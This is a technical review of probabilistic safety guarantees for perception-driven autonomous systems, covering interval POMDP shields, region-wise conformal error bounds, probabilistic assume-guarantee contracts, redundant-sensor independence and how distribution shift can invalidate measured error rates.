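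where b(s) is the old probability of state s and T(s, a, s′) is the known probability that action a leads from s to s′. The data determine Z only to within intervals, so many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The exact set of these beliefs is too complicated to track, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with time. The shield therefore stores a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. After each output, it solves a series of linear programs to find new limits that are certain to include every possible belief. An action passes if it is a permitted one with probability at least β under every belief within the limits.

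The paper illustrates one update with two states and no motion. Before the reading, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Perception then reports o, which has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 combines the lowest starting value with the least favourable table:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

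The highest is 27/31, or about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield blocks it at a threshold of β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate the probability of state 1 as 0.73 and allow the action.

A second report of o would raise the lower limit to 0.67, and the shield would then allow the action too. This calculation assumes the second report is new evidence, which it may not be if the same shadow on the taxiway caused both reports. The method tolerates some dependence because the table can change at every step within the intervals. It remains valid as long as the probability of each output, given the state and everything that came before, stays inside its interval. But the width of the intervals depends on the number of images, not on how strongly errors persist.

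### A guarantee with two layers

The first theorem is a conditional guarantee. If the true table lies within the intervals, every action that the shield admits is a permitted one with probability at least β. The second theorem extends this to a run of H steps. It assumes that a permitted action keeps the system in a safe set with probability at least g. (The paper writes γ for this number.) Each step is then safe with probability at least βg, and the result is

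P_data[ P_run(safe for H steps) ≥ (βg)^H ] ≥ 1 − α.

The outer probability is over the images that produced the table, and the inner probability is over runs that use that table. In this report's terms, the control risk is η = 1 − (βg)^H and the calibration risk is α. Adding them gives a single bound.

The proof applies β conditional on the run having been safe so far. Among these runs, however, the admitted action may be permitted with probability below β. This cannot happen if a run that leaves the safe set can never return. The theorem also assumes that the shield always admits at least one action, so it does not cover situations where every action is blocked.

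The inner guarantee weakens quickly with the number of steps. In all the paper's benchmarks g is 1, so only β matters:

| Threshold β | Guaranteed safety over 20 steps | Over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

A 90% guarantee over 20 steps would need β = 0.995. That threshold would block any action with even a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

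### Failing or getting stuck

A shield that blocks every action never causes a wrong move, so Scarbro and Mangal report both how often a run fails and how often it gets stuck because the shield allows no action. TaxiNet runs last 20 steps and Obstacle runs last 25. Obstacle is a grid world with 50 states in which the agent must avoid certain cells but receives only three different outputs.

The table compares the full method, called Envelope, with four others. Single-Belief tracks one belief from the point estimates. Forward sampling tracks 500 sample beliefs, which may miss the worst one. The Observation shield uses only the latest output. The support-based shield, from earlier work by Carr and colleagues, keeps a list of possible states and ignores their probabilities. For each shield, the table shows the threshold with the fewest failures in 200 runs. In the "random" columns, each run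 uses a random table from within the intervals. In the "adversarial" columns, all runs use one table that an optimizer chose to cause many failures.

| Shield (failed / stuck, %) | TaxiNet, random | TaxiNet, adversarial | Obstacle, random | Obstacle, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 27 / 34.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 7.5 / 78.5 |
| Single-Belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 37.5 / 14 | 16 / 52.5 | 12 / 56.5 |
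| Forward sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 34.5 / 22 | 8.5 / 86 | 8.5 / 79 |
| Observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 2 / 98 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1 / 99 | 2 / 98 |

The last two shields fail least because they stop almost every run. Among the others, Envelope has the fewest failures, but it still fails in about a quarter of TaxiNet runs and gets stuck in about four-fifths of Obstacle runs. If the threshold is chosen to maximize safe completions instead, the simpler Single-Belief shield does better than Envelope, safely completing 63% of the random TaxiNet runs compared with 53%, and 42% of the random Obstacle runs compared with 31%.

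Part of the reason is that the stored limits also include beliefs that no table could produce. On TaxiNet, they made an action's worst-case score about 0.05 lower on average than the worst score among many sampled beliefs. At a threshold of 0.95, a reduction slightly larger than 0.05 would block an action that is certainly safe. The method is also slow, taking 83 milliseconds per step on TaxiNet compared with 9 microseconds for Single-Belief, and it was infeasible on a benchmark with 344 states.

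A further comparison on TaxiNet, using different perception data, includes a conformal shield, which turns each reading into a set of states that should contain the true one and blocks every action that would be unsafe in any of them. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of random runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while Envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At its loosest setting, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. It uses neither the history nor the probabilities of the states in the set, so it offers little compromise between these extremes.

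The confidence level used in the experiments is unclear. In the theory, α is the total over all entries, so α = 0.05 gives 95% confidence in the whole table. The experiments use "Clopper–Pearson intervals at significance level α = 0.05", which could also mean 0.05 for each interval. The 256 risks would then add up to 12.8, and the union bound would give no confidence in the table. The failure and stuck rates are less sensitive to this choice, since varying α between 0.01 and 0.30 on TaxiNet had much less effect than varying β. The simulations take every table from within the intervals, so they test only the inner layer of the guarantee. At β = 0.95, 66% of the random TaxiNet runs avoided failure, compared with the guaranteed 36%.

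### A separate error bound for each region

A table of probabilities needs a finite list of outputs. When perception reports a continuous quantity such as position, engineers can instead divide the state space into regions and give each region its own error bound. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) does this with conformal prediction. For each region, the method records only the largest error that occurred there during each calibration run. To limit the measurement risk for a whole run to γ, it allots γ/M to each of the M regions. By the union bound, all the error bounds then hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − γ.

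A verification program then computes every state the system could reach while its errors stay within these bounds. If all of those states are safe, the control risk is zero. The program tracks true states, so it can always select the bound for the correct region.

Extra regions help if errors are large in some places and small in others, because a difficult area no longer determines the bound everywhere. But each new region leaves less of the allowed risk for the others. With 1,500 calibration runs and γ = 0.05, a single region uses the 1,426th smallest error as its bound. With seven regions, each uses the 1,491st, so only nine runs had larger errors. A union bound over regions still needs far fewer calibration runs than one over time steps. For a finite bound, seven regions need at least 139 runs, while 90 time steps would need 1,799.

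The test system is Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from blurred images, and the blur makes the errors much larger in some positions than in others. The track is 1.8 units long, and the table shows the largest uncertainty about the car's position at any of 90 steps:

| Regions | Equal regions | Optimized regions | Time with optimized regions (s) |
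|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 | 2,405 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 2,261 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 | 2,729 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 3,323 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 | 5,249 |

A genetic algorithm chooses the optimized regions, favouring small bounds in places the car visits often or early, since early errors grow over the rest of the run. It uses 500 separate runs, so the data that set the bounds stay independent of the choice of regions. A rival method, which gives each time step its own bound and calibrates on whole runs, reached 0.225 in 1,044 seconds. Three well-placed regions beat it. Five equal regions did worse than four, so the placement of the boundaries matters as much as their number. Extra regions add computing time when the set of possible states crosses a boundary, because the program then has to follow each part separately.

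*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, also optimizes each region's share of the risk. This helped little. On Mountain Car, unequal shares reduced the total size of the reachable sets by about 4% with two regions and made no difference with seven. The paper also tests a small racing car that uses laser distance measurements to steer around a corner. With nine regions, the program could prove that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 for the best time-based version.

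The bounds held in 94.7% to 96.1% of test runs on Mountain Car, close to the 95% target, and in 96.6% to 97.7% on the racing car. Geng and colleagues suggest that a loose union bound is the likely reason for the higher rate on the racing car. This would make sense if bad runs on the race track tend to exceed the bounds in several regions at once, while bad runs on Mountain Car exceed them in just one. Closed-loop shift can invalidate all these bounds, but a table of per-state probabilities stays valid if a new controller visits the states in different proportions.

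### Detection rates that change within a state

A table for a continuous system treats all positions in a cell the same, although a detector may do better at the near end than at the far end. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) add a correction for this. Their example is an emergency braking system that must detect a stationary obstacle in time to stop.

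They sort the images into bins by distance and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, with a union bound over the bins. Each interval covers only the average rate in its bin, so they also fit a smooth logistic curve to all the data and widen the interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across the bin. In their synthetic test, the detection rate is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so a bin covering these distances needs an extra 24 percentage points on each side. A one-metre bin in the same range needs only about 2.5 points, but it contains a tenth as many images, so its interval is wider before this adjustment.

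The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the data, the system's true probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values the model checker finds across all detection rates within the intervals. The theorem assumes that the true detection rate varies within each bin by no more than the fitted curve does. The paper does not prove this assumption, and a detector that fails at one particular distance would violate it.

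In the synthetic test, the full method's range contained the true probability for every bin width. Without the extra widening, the range contained it only for very narrow bins. Cleaveland and colleagues then tested an object detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The full method again gave a correct range for every bin width, while a model built from point estimates never did. This test used 181,000 images, so a safety probability computed from an ordinary confusion matrix can be wrong even with plenty of data.

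Those images came from only 500 drives, about 360 from each. A Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent trials, but successive frames from one drive are not independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The extra widening may have made up for this in the experiments, but the theorem does not account for this dependence.

### A separate table for each scenario

Detection rates also depend on conditions that do not appear in the state at all, such as the light. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91% of bright images and on 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table for each condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 steps, and they chain scenarios together to model a run in which the light changes. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and heading straight with probability of at least 90%, the worst-case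 probabilities of failure are:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3% |
| Bright | Dark | 32% |
| Dark | Bright | 37% |
| Dark | Dark | 55% |
| Pooled table | Pooled table | 31% |

The pooled table combines all the images, as if the light changed at random at every step. Its 31% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The detector that works in most buildings and never in the rest has the same problem.

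For each scenario and starting state, PRISM computes the probability of failure and the probability of ending in each possible state. Matrix multiplication then chains the scenarios together. The risk of a sequence of two scenarios is the risk in the first plus the risk in the second, weighted by the probability of each state in which the first can leave the aircraft. No failure is counted twice, so this sum is exact for the model and no union bound is necessary.

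If the order of scenarios is unknown, a further rule still gives a bound. Engineers look for a condition on the starting probabilities with two properties: the risk in one scenario is at most ε, and the aircraft meets the condition again at the end if it has not failed. After k scenarios, the risk is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

This does not assume that failures in different scenarios are independent, because ε limits the risk in each scenario given that the aircraft has survived the earlier ones. The paper illustrates the rule with two states, whose risks per scenario are 0.2 and 0.1 and whose probabilities cannot exceed 0.7. The paper gives ε = 0.15, but the correct value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, which is the risk when the riskier state has probability 0.7.

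For TaxiNet in bright light, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark conditions, Watson and colleagues need ε = 0.306, and the bound exceeds 50% after two scenarios. In their other example, a simulated race car on a straight track, they find a condition with ε = 0, so the risk in the model stays at zero for any number of straight segments.

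These figures treat the measured tables as exact. Confidence intervals would make the guarantees more reliable, but separate tables need more data. Two TaxiNet tables together have 512 entries instead of 256, and each uses only the images from its own lighting condition.

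## Multiplying failure probabilities under independence

A state-by-state model multiplies probabilities across time steps, assuming that each reading is independent of earlier ones once the state is known. Engineers assume something similar about whole modules when they multiply the modules' success or failure probabilities. How much this assumption matters depends on whether the system needs all of its modules to work or only one.

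Suppose a perception module and the controller that uses its output each fail on 1% of journeys. The robot needs both modules in this chain, so the union bound on its failure probability is 2%, and assuming independence lowers this only to 1.99%. Independence matters much more for redundant modules, such as a camera and a radar that look for the same obstacles, because the system fails only if both do. If each fails on 1% of journeys, independent failures coincide on only 0.01% of journeys, but failures with a common cause can coincide on the full 1%.

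Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that wrongly assuming independence causes opposite errors for chains and redundant systems. When failures tend to coincide, multiplying success probabilities underestimates a chain's reliability, while multiplying failure probabilities overestimates a redundant system's reliability.

### Contracts for a chain of modules

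An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption about a module's surroundings and a guarantee about how the module behaves when that assumption is true. For the wet-floor robot's controller, the assumption might be that the position error stays below half a metre, and the guarantee might be that the robot stays out of the wet area.

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, add probabilities to such contracts. Some of a module's inputs are random, with a distribution that the contract specifies, and the others may take any value. A module meets its contract with level β if, with probability at least β over the random inputs, it behaves as guaranteed whatever the other inputs are. If two modules meet their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, the theorem states that together they meet the combined contract with level

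β₁ · β₂.

The two contracts must have no random inputs in common, and neither module may control a random input of the other. The definition of the combined contract then gives the two sets of random inputs a product distribution, which makes them independent. The combined system meets both contracts whenever each module's random inputs take values for which that module meets its own contract. Under the product distribution, this happens with probability at least β₁β₂.

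A perception module and its controller easily violate these conditions. If the controller's contract treats the position error as random noise, then perception controls one of the controller's random inputs. For this case, Delahaye and Caillaud offer a "wrapper" that turns the position estimate into an input that may take any value, so the controller has to work for every estimate its assumption allows. A measurement-robust barrier function can do this, since it tolerates any error up to b. CORE's controller cannot, because its control risk comes from the detector's random misses.

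The influence also runs the other way, through closed-loop shift. Inputs that are separate variables in the contracts can still share a cause. For example, rain can blur the camera image and make the wheels slip, but under the product distribution, blur and slip are independent.

Without independence, the guaranteed level is β₁ + β₂ − 1, which is the union bound written with success probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for three layers. It draws on the contract theory that Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay developed further in *Probabilistic contracts* (2011). The 2026 paper's example is a care-home robot directed by a language model. One layer checks the plan against the instructions and the house rules, another checks that the robot can handle conditions in the building,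 and a third keeps its movements safe. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the robot is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

The paper also proposes a tighter bound, which is wrong as printed. It takes the union bound and adds the probability that both layers fail, for each of the three pairs of layers. If all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never fail otherwise, the robot is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Adding the joint failure probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which in this example is exactly 0.9.

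Their most precise formula is the chain rule, p₁ · p₂|₁ · p₃|₁₂, where each factor after p₁ is a layer's success rate among the runs in which the earlier layers succeeded. Like most of Baumann and Schön's calculation, this multiplication doesn't require independence, but engineers have to measure each later layer on only those runs. For example, they can't use a controller's success rate over all runs in place of its success rate when perception works.

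Confidence levels can be multiplied too. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, combines two contracts that hold with confidence c₁ and c₂ into a statement with confidence c₁c₂, if the verification procedures are independent. Engineers can make the procedures independent by testing each contract on its own random sample.

### Combining confidence during a run

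A contract's level is fixed before the robot starts, but evidence about its assumptions arrives while the robot runs. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use this evidence to estimate whether a safety proof currently applies. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds. A composition function combines two monitors' estimates, M₁ and M₂, into one confidence value. Options include the product M₁M₂ and an average that gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less.

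The theory for the product assumes that, among moments with the same combined confidence, the two assumptions hold or fail independently. It also assumes that the combined value carries no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's own monitor provides. If the monitors' estimates are off by at most e₁ and e₂, and the product is x, then both assumptions hold with probability at least

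(x − e₁)(x − e₂),

as long as x is larger than both errors. For x = 0.9 and errors of 0.05, this is 0.72. The union bound gives 0.70 from the same premises without requiring the two assumptions to be independent. At lower confidence, the gap is wider: for x = 0.6, the values are 0.30 and 0.10.

Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But when both assumptions must hold, as in the theorem, a shared cause makes the product too low, which errs on the side of safety. Their warning does apply to redundant sensors, where only one of two assumptions needs to hold.

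The tests used Mountain Car and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In Mountain Car, one assumption concerns the starting position and sensor noise, and the other the steepness of the hill. The table compares the stated confidence with how often runs were safe. "Average gap" is the mean difference between the two, and "largest overestimate" is the worst case among ten ranges of confidence. If the largest overestimate is negative, confidence was too low in every range.

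| Confidence from | Mountain Car: average gap | Mountain Car: largest overestimate | Underwater vehicle: average gap | Underwater vehicle: largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Monitor 2 alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
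| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

The product did better than either monitor alone, but it still overstated safety by up to 18 percentage points. The weighted average did badly because it can stay high when one assumption has almost certainly failed, and its theoretical error limit is never below 0.5. Logistic regression had or tied for the smallest average gap. It learns from data from both monitors running at the same time, so it does not need the independence assumption, but engineers cannot develop and calibrate the monitors separately.

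### Redundant sensors in a self-driving car

Multiplying failure probabilities helps far more when modules are redundant. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour for the probability of an accident caused by the car's own sensing. The paper proves that a car following its driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, never causes an accident if it perceives the road correctly, so sensing errors are the main remaining risk apart from hardware and software faults. Showing by direct testing that such errors are rare enough would take more than a billion hours of driving, or about a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars.

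A sensing system can be judged by its effect on driving. It is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the manoeuvre chosen from its output is at most ε worse, by the car's own rating, than the one the car would choose if it knew the true situation. Suppose a stopped car is 150 metres ahead and the sensing system places it 5 metres too far to the side. The error is only about 3% of the distance, but it can make the stopped car appear to be outside the lane, and then the self-driving car does not brake. Several pairs of ε and δ can set separate limits for mild, medium and gross mistakes.

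This definition is mainly for comfort. For safety, a miss is when the system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a ghost is when it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one. A ghost can also cause an accident if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car close behind.

Two subsystems cannot protect against both errors. If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports danger, a miss requires both to fail, but a ghost from either one gets through. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use three subsystems and follow the majority, so that every harmful error requires at least two of them to be wrong together. They assume that any two subsystems satisfy

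P(both miss) ≤ c · P(first misses) · P(second misses),

and likewise for ghosts. They call this one-sided c-approximate independence. Full independence satisfies it with c = 1, and a larger c allows failures to coincide more often.

If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each of the three pairs misses together with probability at most cp². The union bound over the pairs gives 3cp² for misses, and adding the same amount for ghosts gives a total of

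6cp².

With c = 1, each subsystem needs p ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour to reach the target, or at most one miss and one ghost in about 77,000 hours. The paper can therefore replace a billion hours of testing with on the order of 100,000. Confirming p with 95% confidence would take about 230,000 hours without a failure.

The paper gives no measured value of c, but argues that it is small because the sensors tend to fail in different ways. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the paper argues that the camera would tend to miss objects while the lidar would tend to detect false ones because of reflections from airborne particles.

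Separate tests of the subsystems cannot provide one either. Even if engineers ran all three together for 100,000 hours and saw no joint failure, the 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is higher than the rate they require of a single subsystem, so the test would not show any degree of independence between the failures. The testing time falls from a billion hours to 100,000 only because of the assumption about c.

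In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, an Intel position paper, Weast (2020) applies the same reasoning to two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Weast points out that each subsystem has to be able to drive the car by itself, because if the software merges all the sensor data into one picture of the road, mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole picture. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, the paper multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours between joint failures. It calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own figure of one injury crash in 50,000 hours gives a factor of 2,000.

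This calculation also depends on how long failures last. If two independent subsystems each fail at rate λ and each failure lasts τ hours, their failures overlap about 2λ²τ times per hour. With λ = 1/10,000 per hour and failures that last one second, this happens about once in 180 billion hours. If mud stays on the lens for ten hours, and the other subsystem's failures last as long, it happens about once in 5 million hours. That misses the paper's goal of 10 million hours, even though the failures are independent.

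### Failures with a shared cause

A shared cause can raise the joint failure rate by orders of magnitude without changing how often each module fails. Suppose that two detectors each miss an obstacle on one journey in 10,000:

| How the misses arise | Journeys on which both miss | c |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| Only in fog, which occurs on 1% of journeys, and independently there | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
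| One miss in ten has a cause that disables both detectors | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Always together | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the second row, each detector misses on 1% of foggy journeys, so both miss on 0.01% of foggy journeys, or one in a million journeys overall. The detectors do not influence each other, and the dependence comes only from the weather. In the third row, even if engineers eliminated all the separate failures, the joint rate would hardly change.

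Any pair of subsystems is c-approximately independent for some value of c, so the condition means little unless c is specified. For the majority vote, a c of 100 would raise the bound from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Meeting the target again would require subsystems that fail one-tenth as often, and confirming that lower rate would require ten times as much testing.

### Evidence on joint failures

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured joint failures in language-model agents rather than sensors. They used fixed rules to score both agents in 18,000 missions where one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. The paper reports a 39% failure rate for agents that share a model. If each agent failed at that rate independently, both would fail on only about 24% of the missions on which either failed.

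For a redundant pair, these figures would mean that both agents fail on about 37% of missions, compared with 15% under independence, so the second agent would add almost no protection. In the experiment, the second agent worked on the first one's output, so some of the overlap may come from inherited errors. But the association fell significantly when the second agent ran on a different model, which suggests that shared weaknesses also contribute. Using a different model from another company did not reduce it further.

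Different algorithms can also fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an experiment by McDonnell and colleagues (2026) in which three classical learning methods classified network intrusions and hospital readmissions. Joint errors were 3.5 times as frequent as they would have been if the methods had failed independently, and 57% of errors occurred when the methods agreed.

Successive frames from one detector also provide redundancy, since a later frame can make up for an earlier miss. CORE multiplies the miss probabilities across frames, but misses in *TRIM* persist from one frame to the next, which is a reason not to multiply their probabilities.

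None of these results gives a value of c for a camera and a radar. To measure it, engineers would have to run both sensors in the same situations and count how often both fail, only one fails, or neither does. The number of joint failures matters most, and separate test reports for each sensor do not contain it.

More detailed data on how often modules succeed together can also tighten the bound for a chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the lowest reliability possible under any form of dependence, given confidence intervals for how often modules succeed separately and together. For a chain of four agents, data on single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding data on groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%.

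Assuming a standard form of dependence is risky. In one example, three modules each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The Gaussian copula, a common statistical model, gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed, but other distributions with the same single and pairwise rates give a probability as low as 33.0%. More data on single modules and pairs would only make engineers more confident in the 39.2% figure, even if it were wrong.

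When sensor failures are rare, ordinary driving produces data on joint failures very slowly. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is at most one in a million journeys takes about 3 million journeys without a joint failure. Engineers can avoid some of this driving by testing in conditions that are likely to affect both sensors. If fog occurs on 1% of journeys, 30,000 foggy journeys without a joint failure are enough to limit fog's contribution to one in a million. But foggy tests do not limit the joint failure rate on the other 99% of journeys. For those, engineers would still have to drive millions of times or argue from the physics of the sensors that joint failures are negligible.

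## Whether measured error rates hold in deployment

The union bound holds however the failures depend on one another, but any error in γ changes the bound on total risk by the same amount. Suppose η is 0.05 and engineers measured γ as 0.05 in their test buildings. If the measurement function is invalid on 30% of real journeys, the bound on total risk is 0.35 instead of 0.10.

### How γ can change

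Suppose the wet-floor robot approached the sign from the front on 95% of its test journeys and from the side on the other 5%. The measurement function was invalid on 2% of the frontal journeys, but on 40% of the journeys from the side, where the sign looks like a thin line. The measured γ was therefore 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.039. Later changes can make this figure wrong:

| Change after the test | Example | New γ |
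|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop shift: the controller changes which states the robot visits | With a wider safety margin, the robot keeps to the wall and approaches from the side on half of its journeys | 0.21 |
| Deployment shift: the error rate in a given state changes | A new sign design raises the two rates to 10% and 60% | 0.125 |
| Deliberate attack: someone chooses the inputs on which perception fails | Someone places every sign where the detector misses it | 1 |

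In the closed-loop example, the detector is as good as before from each direction, and only the mix of views has changed. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an "endogenous" shift because the system's own controller causes it. In its example, a robot moves among other agents, which react differently once the robot's controller has a safety margin that was absent during calibration. Deployment shift, by contrast, comes from outside the system. For self-driving cars, *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms as possible causes.

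An attack differs from both because the attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of all combinations of sign position and lighting. Someone who wants the robot to enter the wet area can try positions until one works, then use it every time. The error rate in that case is 100%, even though the average is 1%. Lowering the average to 0.1% makes a random search ten times as long, but a position that works is just as reliable once found. If attackers interfere with 5% of journeys, γ rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, and no test of the detector can measure how often attackers will interfere.

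### Safety margins that change the errors

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, encountered closed-loop shift with a conformal shield, which blocks every action that would be unsafe in any plausible state. The calibration images come from a system that acts at random without a shield, but the shield leads the system to other states. The paper therefore cannot prove that an allowed action is safe with the chosen probability. It suggests collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves this to future work. Each recalibration changes the shield, so the process may never converge.

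*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how bad the result can be. A system is safe while its state x is at least zero. The controller's model is ẋ = u, but the real system moves the opposite way, ẋ = −(1 + x)u. During calibration the input is always −0.3, which pushes x upwards, so every run is safe. The conformal rule gives a bound of about 1.34 on the model's error, and this bound is correct for 90% of such runs.

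Engineers then build a barrier function that allows for an error of 1.34. According to the model, a positive input raises x, so the new controller applies one to stay away from the edge. The input actually lowers x, and every run becomes unsafe. At the edge, the model's error is twice the margin. These errors are in a model of the dynamics, but perception errors can depend on the margin in the same way, because the margin determines where the robot goes and the errors depend on its location.

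### Guarantees that hold for any route

Using a worst-case score over all states avoids this circularity, because the bound then holds wherever the planner sends the robot. Dixit and colleagues describe *Perceive with Confidence* as the first end-to-end guarantee for new environments that holds under closed-loop shift. New rooms must still resemble the calibration rooms, so a new type of chair or a dirty lens can invalidate the bound. An attacker might also invalidate it by choosing the furniture, though not by blocking corridors to change the robot's route.

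Error rates for each state also still apply when the route changes. In the sign example, an engineer who knows the rates of 2% and 40% can calculate the new γ of 0.21 before the new controller has driven. This works only if the state includes everything that affects perception. A table that did not record the direction of approach would contain only the average of 3.9%, which would be wrong for the new route.

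Confidence intervals around the measured error rates account for a shift in deployment only if the new rates stay inside them. An attacker who chooses the images can push a rate far outside its interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* includes "adversarial" tests, but they use only error rates within the measured intervals, so they don't cover such an attack.

### Calibrating for a bounded policy change

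If engineers know how much a new controller can change the errors, they can add an allowance for that change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car passing a pedestrian. The car keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. A smaller radius lets the car drive closer, but the pedestrian may then move differently, and engineers can no longer use the old data to set the radius.

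The method proceeds in episodes. In each one, the car drives many times with the current radius r, and the score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. The conformal rule turns these scores into a bound q for the current controller. The next radius r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + β · ‖π(r′) − π(r)‖,

where π(r) is the sequence of control inputs that the planner chooses for radius r, and the norm is the largest difference between the two sequences at any time. The constant β is the most that the pedestrian's path can change per unit of change in the car's inputs.

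This applies adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges a conformal bound by the most that an opponent of limited strength could add to the score. Here the effect of changing the controller is treated as the opponent's change to the score. With probability at least 1 − α over the calibration runs, the next controller is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

Since r′ appears on both sides, the planner has to search for a solution or use a simpler rule. If its inputs change by at most L per unit of radius, and κ = βL is below 1, the smallest radius that is certain to satisfy the condition is

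- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and
- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

For example, suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the new data give q = 1 metre, and κ = 0.5. The next radius is (1 + 1)/1.5 = 1.33 metres. Recalibrating on the new data alone would set it to 1 metre. The extra 33 centimetres allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the smaller radius.

The guarantee assumes that the first radius is safe, that the car and the pedestrian respond smoothly to changes, and that engineers know β. The last assumption is hard to meet. In the paper's car-pedestrian model, the worst-case formula gives a β of about 190, even if the two stay at least 0.8 units apart. Where the radius determines the path, widening the radius by one unit requires a speed change of at least 0.2, because a run lasts only five time units. This makes κ at least 38. The simple rule requires κ below 1, so the experiment must have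 used a far smaller value than the formula gives. The paper allows engineers to estimate β from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

In the car-pedestrian simulation, the prediction deliberately ignored that the pedestrian avoids the car. With a 90% target and 1,000 runs per episode, the radius shrank to about 0.78, and coverage, the share of runs inside the radius, stayed at the target. When the software recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius settled. Coverage also fell sharply when the software calibrated only once, at the start.

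In a second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, coverage stayed above 90%, and no collisions occurred. But all the rival rules were collision-free too. The paper attributes this to the other quadcopters, which had been trained to avoid collisions and so changed their behaviour very little in response to a new controller.

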